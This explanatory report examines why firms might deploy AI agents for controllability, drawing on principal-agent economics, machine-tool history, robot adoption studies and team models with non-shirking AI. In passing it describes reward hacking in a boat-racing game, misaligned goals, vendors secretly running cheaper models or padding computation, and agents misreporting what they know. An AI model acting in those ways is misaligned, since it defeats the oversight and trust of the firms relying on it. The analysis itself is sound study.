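# Controllability as a reason for firms to deploy autonomous AI agents

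## What it means for a firm to control a worker or an AI agent

A firm that receives a few thousand invoices a month has to match each one to an order, check that the goods arrived and release the payment. It can hire a clerk to do this or buy an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to plan and carry out multi-step work without a person directing each step. Here the tools are the accounting software, a mailbox and the bank's payment system. The clerk and the AI agent will differ in price, speed and probably skill. They may also differ in how easily the firm can direct them. One suggestion is that an AI agent does not deliberately work slowly, strike, ask for a raise or refuse an order.

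In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) contrast people, most of whom dislike work, with AI agents, whose goals developers can "ostensibly" design so that they never shirk. A firm would then have no need to monitor its agents or enforce compliance. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that AI agents may be harder to control than people, because their inner workings are hard to observe and their goals may differ from the intended ones. Judging between these views requires a definition of control that applies equally well to workers and AI agents.

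### What delegation costs

Economists call the party who hands over work the principal and the party who does it the agent. Because "agent" now also refers to software, this report uses "delegate" for any person or AI agent that does work on the firm's behalf.

Suppose a clerk is told to open every delivery note but approves some invoices unread. The firm sees the payments but not the effort behind them. This is moral hazard, the risk that a delegate will serve its own interest when the firm cannot see its effort or actions. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and distinguishes hidden action from hidden type, which is what the firm does not know about a delegate before hiring or buying it, such as how careful a clerk is or what an AI agent can do. A common remedy for hidden action is to make the job worth keeping by paying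 a rent, which is pay beyond what compensates the worker for the effort. The size of the rent depends on how well the firm can observe the work.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, called the costs of delegation agency costs and divided them into three parts. Monitoring is what the firm spends on watching and restricting the delegate. Bonding is what the delegate spends to assure the firm that it will not do certain kinds of harm, or that the firm will be compensated if it does. The residual loss is what the firm still loses after sensible spending on both, because the delegate's decisions differ from those that would suit the firm best. Jensen and Meckling analyzed only owners and top managers, but they held that the problem exists at every level of a firm. They also defined monitoring broadly to include budget limits, operating rules and pay policies. A rule that the clerk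 needs a second signature above $5,000 therefore counts as monitoring, just as an audit does.

A firm can control an AI agent in some of the ways it controls a worker. It can give software a spending limit, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides what a firm may permit into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights. Pay policies carry over badly. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that a bonus can't motivate software unless someone builds in a concern for money, which would create the conflict of interest that bonuses are meant to fix. Kolt adds that harm from human delegates often comes from poor motivation, while harm from AI agents often comes from poor competence, for instance when a task lies outside the training data.

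Even when an AI agent has no inclination to shirk, the people behind it can have ordinary commercial motives. The agent owns nothing it could pledge as a bond, so any bond has to come from the vendor, who has its own interests. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes how a seller who bills by the amount of computation can gain by padding the work or by secretly running a cheaper model than the customer expects. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms or advertisers who shape what the agent does while its user believes that nobody else influences it.

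### Instructions with gaps

Even a diligent delegate has to know what the firm wants. Ideally, a complete contingent contract would fix the delegate's reward for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why people usually cannot write one. They cannot foresee everything, thinking and drafting cost money, and courts cannot verify some of the relevant facts. For example, even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

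The instruction "Pay every valid invoice within thirty days" has the same problem, because it does not cover what to do when a long-standing supplier emails new bank details the day before a payment. A sensible clerk would telephone the supplier, drawing on law, custom and common sense that nobody wrote into her contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar gaps in reward functions, the numerical statements of a goal that developers use to train some AI systems. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the point-scoring targets without finishing the race. This gap between what an AI agent pursues and what its owner intends is called misalignment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that incentives still matter even though the designer chooses the agent's goal. Once the stated goal differs from the true one, the system pursues the stated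 goal even where this leaves the owner worse off, so the owner again faces a conflict of interests. Their argument mainly concerns reinforcement learning. Today's AI agents run on language models that have been through several further layers of training, and Hadfield and Koh write that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

### Who actually decides

Where instructions run out, somebody still has to choose. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision, which goes to whoever has the information. In their model a manager can always overrule her subordinate. She finds out which option is best for her with probability *E*, and finding out costs her time or money, *g(E)*. The subordinate finds out with probability *e* and recommends the option he likes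 best. If the manager is informed, she picks her own favourite. If she is not, she approves the recommendation, because a blind choice might be worse. Her expected payoff is

*EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)*

where *B* is the gain from her preferred option and *α* is the share of *B* that she can expect from his.

For example, the right answer to a disputed invoice is not obvious. If the manager has time to investigate one dispute in ten (*E* = 0.1) and the delegate understands nine in ten (*e* = 0.9), the delegate in effect decides 81% of them, although the manager has the right to decide them all. How much this hurts the firm depends on *α*.

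Overload lowers *E* because a manager with more subordinates must work harder to learn more about each one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the similar issue of how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Aghion and Tirole also see a benefit in losing some control, since a subordinate whom the manager seldom overrules has more reason to investigate. It is doubtful that this benefit extends to an AI agent, which has no obvious reason to investigate less carefully when a manager often overrules it.

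### Four properties of controllability

Controllability is how far a firm can get a delegate to do what it intends. It has four parts, and they can come apart.

One part of control is whether the delegate takes instructions. Aghion and Tirole quote Herbert Simon's 1951 definition of authority, under which a worker lets the boss choose his actions only within an "area of acceptance". For example, a clerk might process invoices in whatever order the manager likes but refuse to backdate them. A delegate with a wider area of acceptance is more controllable in this respect, whether or not the orders are good. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American agency law that Kolt cites, describes the principal's control as incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

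Predictability is a separate matter, and it also differs from skill. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measures of it that do not depend on average accuracy. For one of them, the tester runs the same task repeatedly and computes (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successes. An AI agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They call this consistency, and use "predictability" for whether a system's stated confidence matches its results. A firm cares about both. Two AI agents with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of checking. Suppose each gets 5% of invoices wrong. If one fails only on invoices in foreign currency, the firm can send those to a person, but if the other's errors can occur on any invoice, somebody has to check them all.

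Inspectability is the firm's ability to tell what a delegate is doing, why, and what it is able to do. Software can log every step it takes, which no clerk does. But a log of steps doesn't show why they were taken, and Kolt treats whether AI agents accurately communicate what they "know" as an open scientific question. Clerks can also give false accounts of themselves.

The last part of control is being able to stop or correct the worker or agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the usual tests for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. A firm can cut off an AI agent's access to its bank account in a second, while dismissing a clerk may take weeks. But the agent may have sent four hundred payments in the minute before anyone noticed, and cutting off its access does not reverse them.

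Controllability covers several properties, so anyone who calls one worker or system more controllable than another has to specify which property they mean. A payment script is predictable, easy to inspect and easy to switch off, but it cannot follow an instruction that its programmer did not foresee. A clerk with twenty years' experience can handle very vague instructions and has well-known habits, but she leaves many of her reasons unrecorded. An AI agent might follow a request in plain English immediately, yet treat the same invoice differently from one day to the next.

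Oversight is any means by which people check, limit, stop or correct a delegate. Verification is the part of oversight that checks whether the work was done as intended.

### Bargaining over pay

A firm's control over how people do their work is different from its bargaining power over what they earn. A clerk who follows every instruction may belong to a strong union and win a large raise. A freelance bookkeeper may have to accept whatever fee the firm offers but still do the books in his own way. Aghion and Tirole also mention bargaining power as a separate influence on who gets his way.

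Workers usually strike to get better terms, and the firm loses output and then pays higher wages. People often confuse this kind of bargaining with a loss of control, probably because a strike looks like disobedience. Some disputes involve both, such as a strike over the speed of an assembly line, which is about how people work. But a firm that buys an AI agent to escape wage demands is mostly making a decision about price. It may also be replacing workers who can demand higher wages with a vendor that can raise its fees, and Stocker and Lehr warn that dependence on AI agents may lock users in.

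### Comparing the two delegates

The firm's choice comes down to a sum that it can work out for each delegate:

*net value = V − P − O − L*

*V* is the value of the output, which depends on speed and skill, after deducting ordinary mistakes. *P* is the price, in wages or fees. *O* is the cost of oversight. *L* is the expected remaining loss from conduct the firm did not intend, calculated as the probability of such conduct times its severity. Rabanser and colleagues score safety in the same way, by how often and how badly an AI agent breaks its constraints. They leave that score out of their overall average because an average hides rare disasters. For the same reason, a firm that one bad payment run could ruin should not rely on the average either.

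Spending more on checking (*O*) usually lowers the loss (*L*), so a fair comparison is one where each delegate has its own best level of oversight, the point at which another dollar of checking would save only a dollar of loss.

Rent complicates the price. The firm pays it because it cannot fully observe the clerk, so it belongs with control even though it appears on the payslip. With *R* for the rent, and subscripts *a* for the AI agent and *c* for the clerk, the gain from switching is

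*(Vₐ − V꜀) + (P꜀ − R − Pₐ) + [R + (O꜀ − Oₐ) + (L꜀ − Lₐ)]*

and the square bracket holds everything due to control. Some invented monthly figures show how differently the same decision can come about.

| Dollars a month | Clerk | Cheap AI agent that needs watching | Expensive AI agent that is easy to direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Price | 5,000 (including 400 rent) | 1,500 | 5,500 |
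| Oversight cost | 800 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Expected remaining loss | 700 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Net value | 2,500 | 4,000 | 3,100 |

The firm is better off with either AI agent than with the clerk. The cheaper agent saves $3,100 on price and loses $1,600 on control, a net gain of $1,500, so the firm deploys it even though it is harder to control. The more expensive agent costs $900 more than the clerk but gains $1,500 on control, leaving the firm $600 ahead.

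A firm deploys an AI agent mainly because of control if the bracketed control term contributes more to the gain than price, speed and skill combined. Control is decisive if the firm would have kept the clerk without it, as in the example of the expensive AI agent. The rival explanations are that price accounts for most of the gain, or that the AI agent is faster or better at the job. In practice, skill and control can be hard to tell apart, because a wrong payment looks the same on the bank statement whether it came from a misread invoice or from a goal that nobody intended.

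Evidence on real choices of this kind comes from machinery, economic models, experiments, company decisions, failures and law, and it bears on three questions. How much of the appeal of AI agents comes from control rather than price, speed or skill? What happens to that appeal when AI agents prove opaque or misaligned, so that *O* and *L* are higher than the firm assumed? Do such failures make firms want more oversight, less oversight or fewer AI agents? The arithmetic alone does not answer the last question. A higher *L* is a reason to check more if checking catches most of the trouble, but if it catches little, the firm may do better to spend less on checking and either bear the loss or give the invoices back to the clerk.

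## Machine tools and robots: earlier machines bought to depend less on workers

After 1945, American metalworking firms had to choose between two new ways of automating machine tools. A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal parts to the right shape and size. Before automation, a skilled worker called a machinist guided it with cranks and levers and judged the cut by touch, sound and sight. One of the new systems still got its instructions from the machinist. In *Social choice in machine design* (1979), the historian David Noble argued that managers preferred the other system largely because it did not.

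### Two ways to make a tape

Manufacturers could already automate a machine that did one job thousands of times. Machine tools were harder to automate because they mostly made small batches of many different parts, so they needed instructions that a firm could easily change. Both new systems stored these instructions on tape.

General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape. When the tape was played back, the machine repeated the movements and produced identical parts. To make a different part, the firm needed a machinist to record another tape.

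In numerical control (NC), a programmer in an office used the engineering drawing to describe the part mathematically, then worked out how the tool had to move to cut it, on as many as five axes. The programmer broke that movement down into coded instructions, sometimes thousands of them, which the machine's controls translated into electrical signals. John Parsons, an Air Force subcontractor in Michigan who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the Air Force in 1949. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated the first machine in 1952.

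The source of the tape mattered because machinists used their skill to limit output as well as to produce it. Pacing, as they called it, gave them time to themselves, spread the work out when they feared layoffs, and kept management from lowering the rate for a job they could do quickly. Managers could not easily stop it because nobody had a reliable way to determine how long a cut should take. This is moral hazard in the sense of the previous section, and record-playback would have preserved it, because if a machinist recorded a leisurely cut, every copy would have been just as slow.

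Noble's evidence that managers cared about depending less on machinists comes largely from interviews with people who had worked on both record-playback and numerical control (NC). A consulting engineer at General Electric said that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds, the number of cuts and output, but with NC "management is no longer dependent upon the operator". One visitor to a record-playback demonstration asked instead for "something that will do what we say, not what we do".

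Labour relations were also bad. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in General Electric's history, and the company's engineers secretly began their automation project soon afterwards. Parsons took care not to tell the union in his own plant about NC. That November *Fortune* magazine published "Machines Without Men", which promised devices that work around the clock, never tire and never demand higher wages. The article inspired Lowell Holmes, who directed General Electric's project, although the system he then built was record-playback, which still needed the machinist. According to Zocalo Public Square's *How 'Automation' Made America Work Harder*, office employers in the early 1950s were drawn to automation less by the computing power than by the fear that their fast-growing clerical staff would unionize.

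Harry Braverman had made the general argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). A firm buys a worker's time and then has to get work out of it, so Braverman held that management tries to separate the planning of a job from its execution. Whoever plans the job can set its pace, and workers who only execute it are cheaper and easier to replace. NC fitted this argument because it moved the planning to an office. But if control is a way of making labour cheaper, we cannot use the argument to work out how much of a machine's appeal is control and how much is price. Noble wanted to separate the two. A machine that raises output per hour by ending workers' pacing looks the same in the accounts as one that raises it in some other way, but only the first gets its advantage from control. Noble also thought that Braverman tended to infer what happened in workshops from what managers had intended.

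### Aircraft parts and Air Force money

The Air Force, which paid for the machines, wanted parts that people could hardly make by hand. That need could explain the purchases without any wish to depend less on workers. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) reports that the first NC tools made helicopter rotor components to a precision that even skilled operators could not readily reach.

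Noble himself supplies much of the evidence for this view. Neither record-playback nor manual methods could do the four- and five-axis cutting that the Air Force specified. NC was also expected to save more on jigs and templates, the custom guides that a workshop otherwise had to make and store. Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading NC. Until 1953 only one machine-tool builder had invested its own money in NC. In 1955 the Air Force committed to buying, installing and maintaining more than 100 NC machines in its contractors' factories, and the other builders joined in.

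This money makes the control motive hard to measure. Aircraft firms worked largely under cost-plus contracts, in which the government covers a firm's costs and adds a profit, so their managers could have whatever system they liked without giving anything up. Firms that had to pay are more informative. Hamilton (1997) found that manufacturers in Britain started four NC projects in the mid-1950s and abandoned all of them when the expected market failed to appear. Boustan and colleagues report that early adoption in the United States hardly went beyond the aircraft industry. Japanese makers then designed less precise but much cheaper tools in the late 1960s, and microprocessors cut costs again in the mid-1970s. Boustan and colleagues estimate that by 1990 computer-controlled tools made up about 25% of the value of machine tools in the motor industry and up to 40% in the most exposed industries.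 Managers outside aircraft presumably disliked pacing as much in 1960 as in 1980, but most bought only after the price had fallen.

Control is a more plausible reason for choosing NC where neither the Air Force nor the shape of the part required it. Record-playback could make ordinary parts to within a thousandth of an inch, just like NC, and it needed no programmers or computers. It would have suited small workshops, but they never saw it. General Electric hardly marketed its version, and Gisholt's disappeared after Giddings and Lewis, a major NC manufacturer, bought the company. Even this evidence is ambiguous, because a firm with an NC business to protect would have shelved a rival product whatever its customers thought of machinists.

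I find the decision about who may edit the programs more telling.

By the late 1970s NC machines had their own computers, so an operator could change a program at the machine. Noble compared General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had a similar workforce and products and the same types of machine. At Lynn only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and management often locked the controls. At Kongsberg the operators routinely reordered, added and removed steps, and a programmer then approved the corrected tape. Noble thought that Lynn's rule led to worse parts and longer stoppages, because a faulty program on the night shift could leave a machine idle until morning. If so, management was giving up output to keep control. Two plants are weak evidence, and Kongsberg had an unusually powerful union. But managers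 at a Connecticut plant first told Noble that programming was too difficult for operators, and when he had answered their objections, one admitted that management simply didn't want operators to do it.

Managers without unions also wanted control, though often of a different kind. In the early 1980s, researchers for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, visited seven small non-union metalworking shops. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* lists easier machining of complex parts, a shortage of qualified machinists and better control over the shop among the owners' reasons for buying NC. The owners largely wanted predictability, so that they could estimate costs more accurately when bidding and promise more reliable delivery dates.

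The size of the plants that bought NC also suggests that control was not the main motive. In a December 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a firm in the NC business, argued that small workshops had adopted NC because it was practical for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the NC equipment. They also had 60% of all machine tools. If firms had bought NC mainly to control large, organized workforces, large plants should have had a higher share of NC equipment than of machine tools overall.

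According to the obituary *David F. Noble* (2011), the historian Merritt Roe Smith admired Noble's later book on the subject, *Forces of Production* (1984), but faulted it for disregarding economic interpretations. That criticism seems fair for the spread of NC, which followed subsidy and price, but it applies less to Noble's account of how plants organized the work once they had the machines.

### What the machines still needed

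NC took much of the planning away from machinists, but firms still needed their skill. Cutting tools wear down, castings vary, and clamped metal springs back after the cut. The tape held the same instructions whatever the state of the casting, and those instructions could contain the programmer's mistakes, so somebody had to watch and correct the machine. Many manufacturers first put unskilled people on the job and soon changed their minds, partly because a crash could wreck very expensive equipment. OTA's researchers found that a large aircraft maker still needed skilled operators, although the work had become more boring.

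Operators then began pacing their work again. They had dials for overriding the programmed feed, the rate at which the tool advances into the metal, and Noble found workshops where every dial was set to 70 or 80 percent. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 percent. Others locked the dials, which caused worse problems because operators needed them to turn out usable parts. Management could not stop machinists from using the dials to slow down the job without also stopping them from using the dials to rescue parts.

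Firms also came to depend on other people. NC required programmers, and OTA found that maintenance became more demanding as plants linked their machines together, because one failure could stop several operations. The overall evidence on skill is mixed. Adler's *Automation and skill* (1987) concluded that recent research favoured the upgrading of skills over deskilling. Boustan and colleagues cite one study in which machine shops replaced machinists with less skilled machine tenders, and another in which firms with computer-controlled tools demanded more of newly hired operators.

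Boustan and colleagues estimate that when the computer-controlled share of an industry's machine tools rose by ten percentage points, its production workforce fell by about 11%. The losses were concentrated in non-union jobs, and union employment showed no relation to the new tools, which does not fit a simple account of firms using machines to get rid of unions. Unionized firms may have adopted the tools more slowly, but Boustan and colleagues think it more likely that unions accepted them in return for job protection. When General Motors refitted its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in the 1980s, for example, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees.

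### Strikes, unions and industrial robots

*Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) compares countries to examine how far workers' bargaining power affects automation in general, which a single industry cannot show. In 2013 the motor industry had 5 industrial robots per thousand employees in Ireland, 40 in the Netherlands and roughly 100 in France and Japan, although robot prices probably differed little between these countries.

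Presidente's explanation is hold-up. Suppose a carmaker installs a press that stamps body panels and then hires people to run it. The press is worth little to anyone outside the industry. If the workers refuse to work, the firm loses much of what it has already spent, and workers who know this can ask for more. In Presidente's model the wage is

*w = β[pf(k) − rk(1 − σ)]*

where *pf(k)* is revenue, *rk* is the cost of the capital, *β* is the workers' bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1, and *σ* is the share of the capital cost that the firm cannot recover if production stops. Take a revenue of 200, a capital cost of 100 and *β* = 0.5. If the firm could recover all its capital (*σ* = 0), the workers would get half of the remaining 100, or 50. If it could recover nothing (*σ* = 1), they would get half of the whole 200, and the firm would have nothing left after paying for the press.

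Robots in the model replace workers completely and the firm does not have to bargain with them, so they are most attractive where labour is strong and the firm has much to lose. When machinery still needs workers, the model predicts that the firm will invest less where labour is strong, because the workers can claim part of the return.

Presidente tests this on 35 OECD countries and 18 industries between 1993 and 2015. An industry counts as having high sunk costs if American firms in it bought little second-hand equipment in 1994, and the United States is left out of the comparison. The analysis controls for anything that affects a whole country in a given year, such as its unemployment benefits, and anything that affects an industry everywhere, such as better machine vision. In industries with high sunk costs, going from the weakest to the strongest labour rights, employee representation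 or union coverage was associated with 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots per thousand workers a year than in an average industry. The mean was about 0.5. The share of workers in a union made no clear difference. As the model predicts, total investment in these industries was 26% lower in countries with constitutional labour rights.

In a separate test, Presidente uses strike activity in each country and broad sector, from the years before the robot data begin, to check whether strike-prone sectors bought more robots as robots became cheaper. Robot prices exist for only a few countries, so Presidente uses the American price of semiconductors instead. In OECD sectors where unusually many workers had gone on strike, a 10% fall in that price was associated with about 60 more robots a year, or 14% of average annual shipments.

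This result is fairly weak because it depends on how strikes are measured. It appears when Presidente counts strikes, strikers or total days lost, but not with days lost per worker, the only measure that adjusts for the size of the workforce. Presidente suspects that poor data explain the discrepancy. Another possible explanation is that large sectors have more strikers and also increase their robot purchases more when prices fall. Controls for fixed differences between sectors would not remove that effect.

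Presidente also estimates how much labour institutions account for differences between countries in the growth of robots per worker, using data on up to 53 countries from 1995 to 2013. Removing an institution from the regression reduces the regression's explanatory power (its adjusted R²) by between 10% and 34%, depending on the institution and the set of countries. The regression behind the 34% explains about 59% of the variation, so the institution accounts for at most about a fifth of all the variation. Population ageing matters at least as much. In an earlier version, Presidente (2019) put the contribution of institutions at 30%, three times that of demographic trends, so the ranking of the two depends heavily on the data and method. Presidente does not claim to have shown that labour institutions cause automation.

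### Conflict or cooperation

Data on whole industries cannot show what happens inside a workplace. *Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) uses a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. About 7% of all workplaces used robots, compared with 12% of those with employee representation, meaning a union, works council or similar body. After allowing for country, industry, size and other differences, Belloc and colleagues find that workplaces with employee representation were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots.

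If firms bought robots to escape conflict, the link between employee representation and robot use should weaken after controlling for conflict. Belloc and colleagues controlled for industrial action over the previous three years and managers' ratings of relations with staff, and the link remained. There was also some evidence that workplaces with bad relations used fewer robots. The link remained when they controlled for employees' influence over dismissals, and lost statistical significance only when they controlled for employees' influence over training, the organization of work and working time. They suggest that representatives make robots easier to introduce by helping to arrange retraining and flexible hours. Higher pay seems a less likely explanation, because the link appears only where wage bargaining is centralized and local representatives probably have little say over wages. The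 survey had no wage data to check this.

The test for conflict has a timing problem, though. Managers reported strikes from the past three years, while some of their robots may have been installed ten years ago. A firm that bought robots after a bitter strike, and had fewer strikes as a result, would appear in the survey as a workplace with robots and little conflict.

Belloc and colleagues also expect hold-up to discourage robots, whereas Presidente expects it to encourage them. They disagree about whether the robots can run without the workers. If the robots can't, workers can hold up the owner of a robot just as they can the owner of a press. NC machines did need their operators.

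Conflict and cooperation may well matter at different stages. Strong labour gives a firm a reason to automate, and worker representatives in the plant then affect whether automation goes ahead and how well it works. Parker (2022) recounts in *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* that automation plans led dockworkers to shut down the port of Rotterdam for 24 hours in January 2016. After several more strikes, they accepted the plans that July in exchange for job guarantees into 2020.

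Belloc and colleagues also found that the use of data analytics, which they treat as a form of AI, was 3.8 percentage points higher where employees had representation. But the survey question covered any digital tool for analysing data, so the result is weak evidence about AI agents that carry out work themselves.

### Cheaper bargaining and easier direction

The robot studies support a link between workers' bargaining power and automation, though its size and cause remain uncertain. They do not measure whether robots were easier to direct than people. In Presidente's model, a robot is attractive because it does not bargain over the return on the firm's investment. The extra pay that workers win through hold-up differs from the rent in the previous section, which a firm pays because it cannot see how hard somebody works. The carmaker could watch every worker perfectly and still have to pay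 extra because of hold-up. Most of the saving from a robot is therefore a price advantage, and the robot could be worth buying even if it needed more supervision than the workers it replaced.

The evidence on ease of direction comes from numerically controlled (NC) machine tools, and it differs between the parts of controllability. The machine followed the programmer's instructions without setting its own pace, and small workshops valued its predictability. But it could not detect when the instructions no longer suited the metal it was working on, so firms needed a skilled person to stop or correct it, and that person could still slow the work.

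## A model of a team in which the AI agent never shirks

In Presidente's account, robots attract firms because they do not bargain. Machines might also attract firms because they work just as hard when nobody is watching. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, isolate this second reason with a model in which an AI agent does a task no better than a worker, and its effort costs the firm exactly what the same effort costs the worker. The only difference is that the worker may shirk and the AI agent never does. Any gain from replacing a worker must therefore come from the absence of moral hazard.

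### What one worker's rent is worth

A single worker shows where the gain comes from. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if he makes an effort and 0.6 if he doesn't, and the effort is worth $10 to him in time and tiredness. The firm sees only whether the project succeeded, so it can pay a bonus *b* for success but not for effort. He makes the effort if

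*0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.6b*

which means that the smallest bonus that works is 10/(0.8 − 0.6) = $50. His expected pay is 0.8 × 50 = $40. Of this, $10 covers his effort and $30 is rent. The firm cannot get the rent back by fining him when the project fails, because models of this kind usually rule out negative pay.

An AI agent that costs $10 saves the firm the $30. The firm loses this advantage once the cost of overseeing the agent plus the expected remaining losses reaches $30.

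The saving can also be smaller than that from the start. If the firm had a better measure of the worker's performance, so that work without effort succeeded only 40% of the time, a bonus of $25 would be enough and the rent would fall to $10. The firm may also not be paying for effort at all. Effort adds 0.2 to the chance of success and costs the firm $40, so the firm should pay for it only if success brings in more than $200. If success brings in $100, the firm does better to pay no bonus, let the worker coast and expect $60. The AI agent would bring in an expected $80 and cost $10, leaving $70, only $10 more than the firm gets from the coasting worker.

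### Three workers in a row

Cheng and colleagues study teams of three or more workers. The firm first announces a bonus for each worker, payable if the project succeeds, and the probability that it will replace each of them with its one AI agent. It does not reveal whether it has replaced anyone. The workers then act in sequence, and each sees whether the person or AI agent just before him made an effort. If he sees shirking, he knows it was a person, but if he sees effort, he can't tell which it was. At the end, the firm sees whether the project succeeded and pays any bonuses due.

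Each extra effort raises the chance of success by more than the one before it. A worker who sees that his predecessor shirked therefore has less to gain from his own effort, so he shirks too, and so does everyone after him. Cheng and colleagues call this a domino effect. It helps the firm, because anyone tempted to shirk knows that he will probably bring down the whole project and lose his bonus. The bonus that worker *i* needs is

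*wᵢ = c / (pₙ − ζᵢ)*

where *c* is the cost of effort, *pₙ* is the chance of success if everybody works, and *ζᵢ* is the chance of success if worker *i* shirks. This is the same calculation as for the single worker, with *ζᵢ* in place of 0.6. The first worker's shirking sets off the longest chain, so he needs the smallest bonus. The last worker has nobody after him and needs the largest.

An AI agent in the middle of the row stops the first worker's shirking from spreading to the last worker. The agent works whatever the first worker did, and the last worker sees its effort and works too, so the first worker can shirk with less risk of losing his bonus.

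Cheng and colleagues give formulas for projects in which every shirker cuts the chance of success by the same proportion. The table applies them to an invented team with three positions, where each shirker halves the chance, effort costs $10, and success is certain if no one shirks.

| Where the firm puts the AI agent | First position | Middle position | Last position | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
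| Nowhere | $11.43 | $13.33 | $20.00 | $44.76 |
| First | $10.00 (AI) | $13.33 | $20.00 | $43.33 |
| Middle | $20.00 | $10.00 (AI) | $20.00 | $50.00 |
| Last | $13.33 | $20.00 | $10.00 (AI) | $43.33 |
| At random: first 45%, last 55% | $13.33 if a person | $16.33 | $20.00 if a person | $42.66 |

Replacing the last worker with an AI agent saves the firm only $1.43. The firm no longer pays his $10 rent, but the other two workers now need a total of $8.57 more. Putting the agent in the middle position leaves the firm worse off than having no AI, even though the agent never shirks.

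The firm pays least when it draws lots to decide whether the AI agent takes the first or the last position. As the AI agent becomes more likely to come last, the firm saves on the last worker's pay at a steady rate, but the middle worker's bonus rises at an increasing rate, so total pay is lowest when that probability is somewhere between zero and one. Cheng and colleagues prove that in any three-worker team of this kind, the firm should never replace the middle worker and should replace the last worker at least as often as the first. They suggest that firms could achieve the same effect by alternating people and AI agents across projects or shifts.

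Even then the firm saves only $2.10 on a wage bill of nearly $45, so spending $2.10 more on oversight would cancel the benefit. For some projects the firm should leave the AI agent idle part of the time. This happens when *p₁² > p₀p₃*, meaning the first effort raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the other two combined. If workers know that the team always includes an AI agent, they know that somebody will supply the first effort, so shirking is less risky for them.

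Handing over only part of each job doesn't help either. If an AI agent does half of a worker's tasks, the worker needs to make only half as much effort, but the agent's work also hides his shirking half the time. His total pay stays the same, and the workers before him need higher pay.

These results hold only while AI agents are scarce. A firm with three of them could pay $30, employ no workers and save all $14.76 of rent. Cheng and colleagues justify the assumption of scarcity by citing executives who had cancelled or postponed AI projects because of computing costs. The gain from drawing lots also depends on secrecy, because if the workers knew where the AI agent was, the firm could not reduce its costs below $43.33.

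The model implies that a controllable AI agent, which follows a rule about when to work, is worth more to the firm than one that always works. Suppose the firm can program the AI agent to stop working whenever the delegate before it has shirked. The domino effect then remains, the firm always puts the AI agent last and saves the last worker's whole rent, and the total cost in the example falls to $34.76.

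### The people who remain

The extra pay in the team model goes to people who work alongside an AI agent. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) find a similar problem when workers use AI themselves. They argue that AI makes acceptable work much easier but excellent work only a little easier, and they cite studies of writing and customer support in which AI mainly helped people reach a basic standard.

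In their model high effort always produces good output, and low effort produces it with probability *q*. The firm can't observe effort, so to get high effort it must pay at least

*(cₕ − cₗ) / (1 − q)*

for good output, where *cₕ* and *cₗ* are the worker's costs of high and low effort. This wage depends on the gap between the two costs. If AI lowers both but lowers *cₗ* by more, the gap widens and the wage goes up, even though careful work has become easier.

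For example, suppose good output is worth $24, *q* is 0.5, and high effort costs the worker $10 while low effort costs $4. High effort requires a wage of $12, which leaves the firm $12 and the worker $2. Low effort would require only $4 but leave the firm an expected $8, so the firm chooses high effort. Now suppose AI reduces the two effort costs to $9 and $1. The wage needed for high effort rises to $16, which leaves the firm only $8. Low effort now requires only $1 and leaves an expected $11, so the firm switches to it. The firm's profit falls from $12 to $11, and the worker's gain falls from $2 to nothing.

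Fahn and colleagues call this a switch from a good job to a bad job, meaning one with less pay, discretion and responsibility for quality. They connect it to Braverman's account of deskilling, but here the firm simplifies the job because trusting the worker has become more expensive. In this example the firm would rather not have the AI, but Fahn and colleagues argue that firms often have no say, because employees can use a chatbot to draft their work without telling anyone.

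The outcome depends on the workers' other options. If they have good offers elsewhere, the firm already has to pay them enough to prevent shirking, and AI raises the firm's profit. The argument also doesn't cover a worker whom an AI agent replaces entirely, and is more relevant to whoever checks the agent's work. Checking seems to fit the assumption well because a quick look through a plausible report takes almost no effort, a careful check takes nearly as long as before, and both usually end in the same approval.

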